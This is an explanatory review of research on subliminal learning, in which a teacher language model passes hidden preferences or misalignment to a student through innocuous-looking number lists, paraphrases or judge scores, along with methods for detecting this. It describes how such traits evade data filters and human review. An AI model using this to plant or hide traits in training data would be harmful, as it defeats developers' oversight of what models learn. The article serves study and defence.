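Gisler and colleagues used one model to discard unfaithful paraphrases and a second to check the rest, of which it rejected about 2% or less. When the researchers read the rejected dolphin and eagle paraphrases of hostile sentences, they found nine that had softened or reversed the criticism. They also looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used unusually often. "Wave" appeared five times, compared with once in the neutral set, but always where it made sense, such as in a sentence about sound. Nobody read the whole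 set to check its meaning, so a few faint hints may remain.

The signal can be easier to detect in the data as a whole. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the small open model Pythia-160M and two variants of it, the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect. In four larger OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across answers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The order of the numbers therefore seems to matter more in some models than in others. An auditor with a comparison set from an unbiased copy might notice that some numbers were too common, but couldn't tell from the frequencies that the difference had anything to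 do with owls.

### Why almost any data will do

Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that the teacher then takes a small training step d towards loving owls. This step also slightly changes its answers to number prompts, by about Jd, where J records how strongly each parameter affects those answers. The student now trains to close that gap. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the answer, so with a squared-error loss and a step size η, the student's step is

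s = η Jᵀ J d

Its overlap with the teacher's step is

s · d = η |Jd|²

The overlap is a square, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the training data are about. It is zero only if the teacher's step left its answers to the student's training prompts unchanged. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that a small enough imitation step cannot make the student worse by the measure used to train the teacher.

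A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Let a be the strength of its preference for owls, and let its answer to a number prompt be a + 2b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. The teacher's a then rises to 3, so its answer becomes 3. The student, trained only to answer 3, ends at a = 0.6 and b = 1.2. Its answer matches the teacher's exactly, and it has a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls.

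For a student of different origin, the answer is −a + 2b. Training it to answer 3 moves its parameters to a = −0.6 and b = 1.2, which slightly weakens its preference for owls. In a real network, the effect of each parameter depends on all the others, which is why the starting point matters.

The theorem assumes that both models start from the same parameters, that the teacher's parameters have changed only a little, and that the student takes one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the same result over a long training run. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because a prompt changes the teacher's input, not its parameters.

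Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. A teacher network learned the digits. A student network with the same starting parameters saw only images of random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

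The student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). But 78% of the steps pointed slightly in that direction, which was enough to improve recognition over the whole run. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each step, the student copied the meaningless outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

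Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that prompting a teacher language model with a sentence such as "You love cats" shifts its activations largely in one direction. Training a student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, while training on numbers from a neutral teacher hardly did. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students moved on average 26% of the way along their teacher's direction.

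### Models with different origins

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass preferences between different models. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because each model links a preference to numbers in its own way. Shifting the OLMo model towards an animal or emotion made it worse at predicting the numbers a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer between dissimilar models by running thousands of trials. They counted how often a student was more likely to name the animal than all the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. By chance, this would rarely happen more than 5% of the time.

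| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
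| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out the students that gained little or nothing, so it overstates the typical effect. The largest gains between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually small without it. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry meaning that number lists can't.

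### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their experiments, a preference for cats passed on best with a small set and one for eagles with a larger set, but neither was passed on when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full training in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Tang and colleagues found one in Pythia-160M, so "artifact" is too strong as a general description. It is still uncertain whether full training passes on preferences in large models.

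The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. In tests by Nief and colleagues, one student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, and in 13% without it.

A preference can survive repeated copying. Vo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a model on number sequences from a teacher model that favored owls, used that student's numbers to train the next copy, and continued for ten generations. Owls appeared in 56% of the first generation's answers and 21% of the tenth's. They had picked two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' answers passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

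### What can still detect it

The usual remedies are hard to apply here. Reweighting needs a group and a label for each example, and a list of numbers has neither. Filters and human reviewers both need some sign of the preference in the data. Data that passes screening can even make a model misaligned, so that it acts against its developers' intentions. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on checks of training data in isolation.

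Weights can affect a hidden preference if someone already knows what it is. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher. They trained the model on random numbers and ignored selected ones, which amounts to giving those a weight of zero. But they chose the numbers by calculating how each would affect the model's preference for a particular animal. Kitkana and Arora likewise needed real digits to work out which part of each step to remove.

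Testing the student's behaviour can work even when inspecting the data finds nothing. Gisler and colleagues asked each model 50 questions 200 times, which was enough to detect a change of two or three points for elephants and wolves. Such a test should also cover related preferences. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75% of the cases they examined. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

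The test should also use several prompts. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers. The students' activations had still shifted in the owl-preferring teachers' direction, and shifting the original model's activations as the students' had shifted made it mention owls in 19% of answers. Comparing a model's activations before and after training might therefore reveal a preference that a behaviour test misses, though the change can be hard to interpret. When Hadley and Gultepe translated such changes into words, they got "cats" if they had created the teacher's preference by editing its activations, but mostly unrelated words if they had used a prompt.

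Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where training data came from and testing the model that produced it. From these records, a developer could also see whether teacher and student share an origin and, if so, choose a less closely related teacher. The records should include any model that scores the student's work. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's hidden trait could reach the student through its scores alone.

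### How far this resembles social bias

A love of owls is much simpler and stronger than most social biases. Vo and colleagues' teacher models mentioned owls in every answer, whereas a biased hiring model might favour one group by five points. Cloud and colleagues also considered the traits they studied simplistic, according to Nature Asia's summary of their 2026 journal article. Later work is closer to social bias. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) passed on biases that take several words to express. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) extends this research to stereotypes about race, gender, religion and class.

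Social bias also usually comes from text in which people can find it, for example by counting how often stories make the nurse a woman. Some of Tang and colleagues' experiments were closer to this case, because the teacher learned its preference from invented documents about people's love of an animal. Moving the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about equally biased but made the student's preference much weaker. In these experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, including animal names, which gave it more information than a list of numbers would.

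A student that starts as a copy of its teacher already has the social biases the shared model learned from ordinary text. Subliminal learning can pass on only what differs between them. It could bring back a bias if a developer debiased a model and then trained it on harmless-looking text from the earlier, biased version. If the two versions were still close, the same calculation suggests that each small training step would move the debiased model back towards the old one. The animal experiments did not test this, but a developer could by running the same paired test before and after the training.
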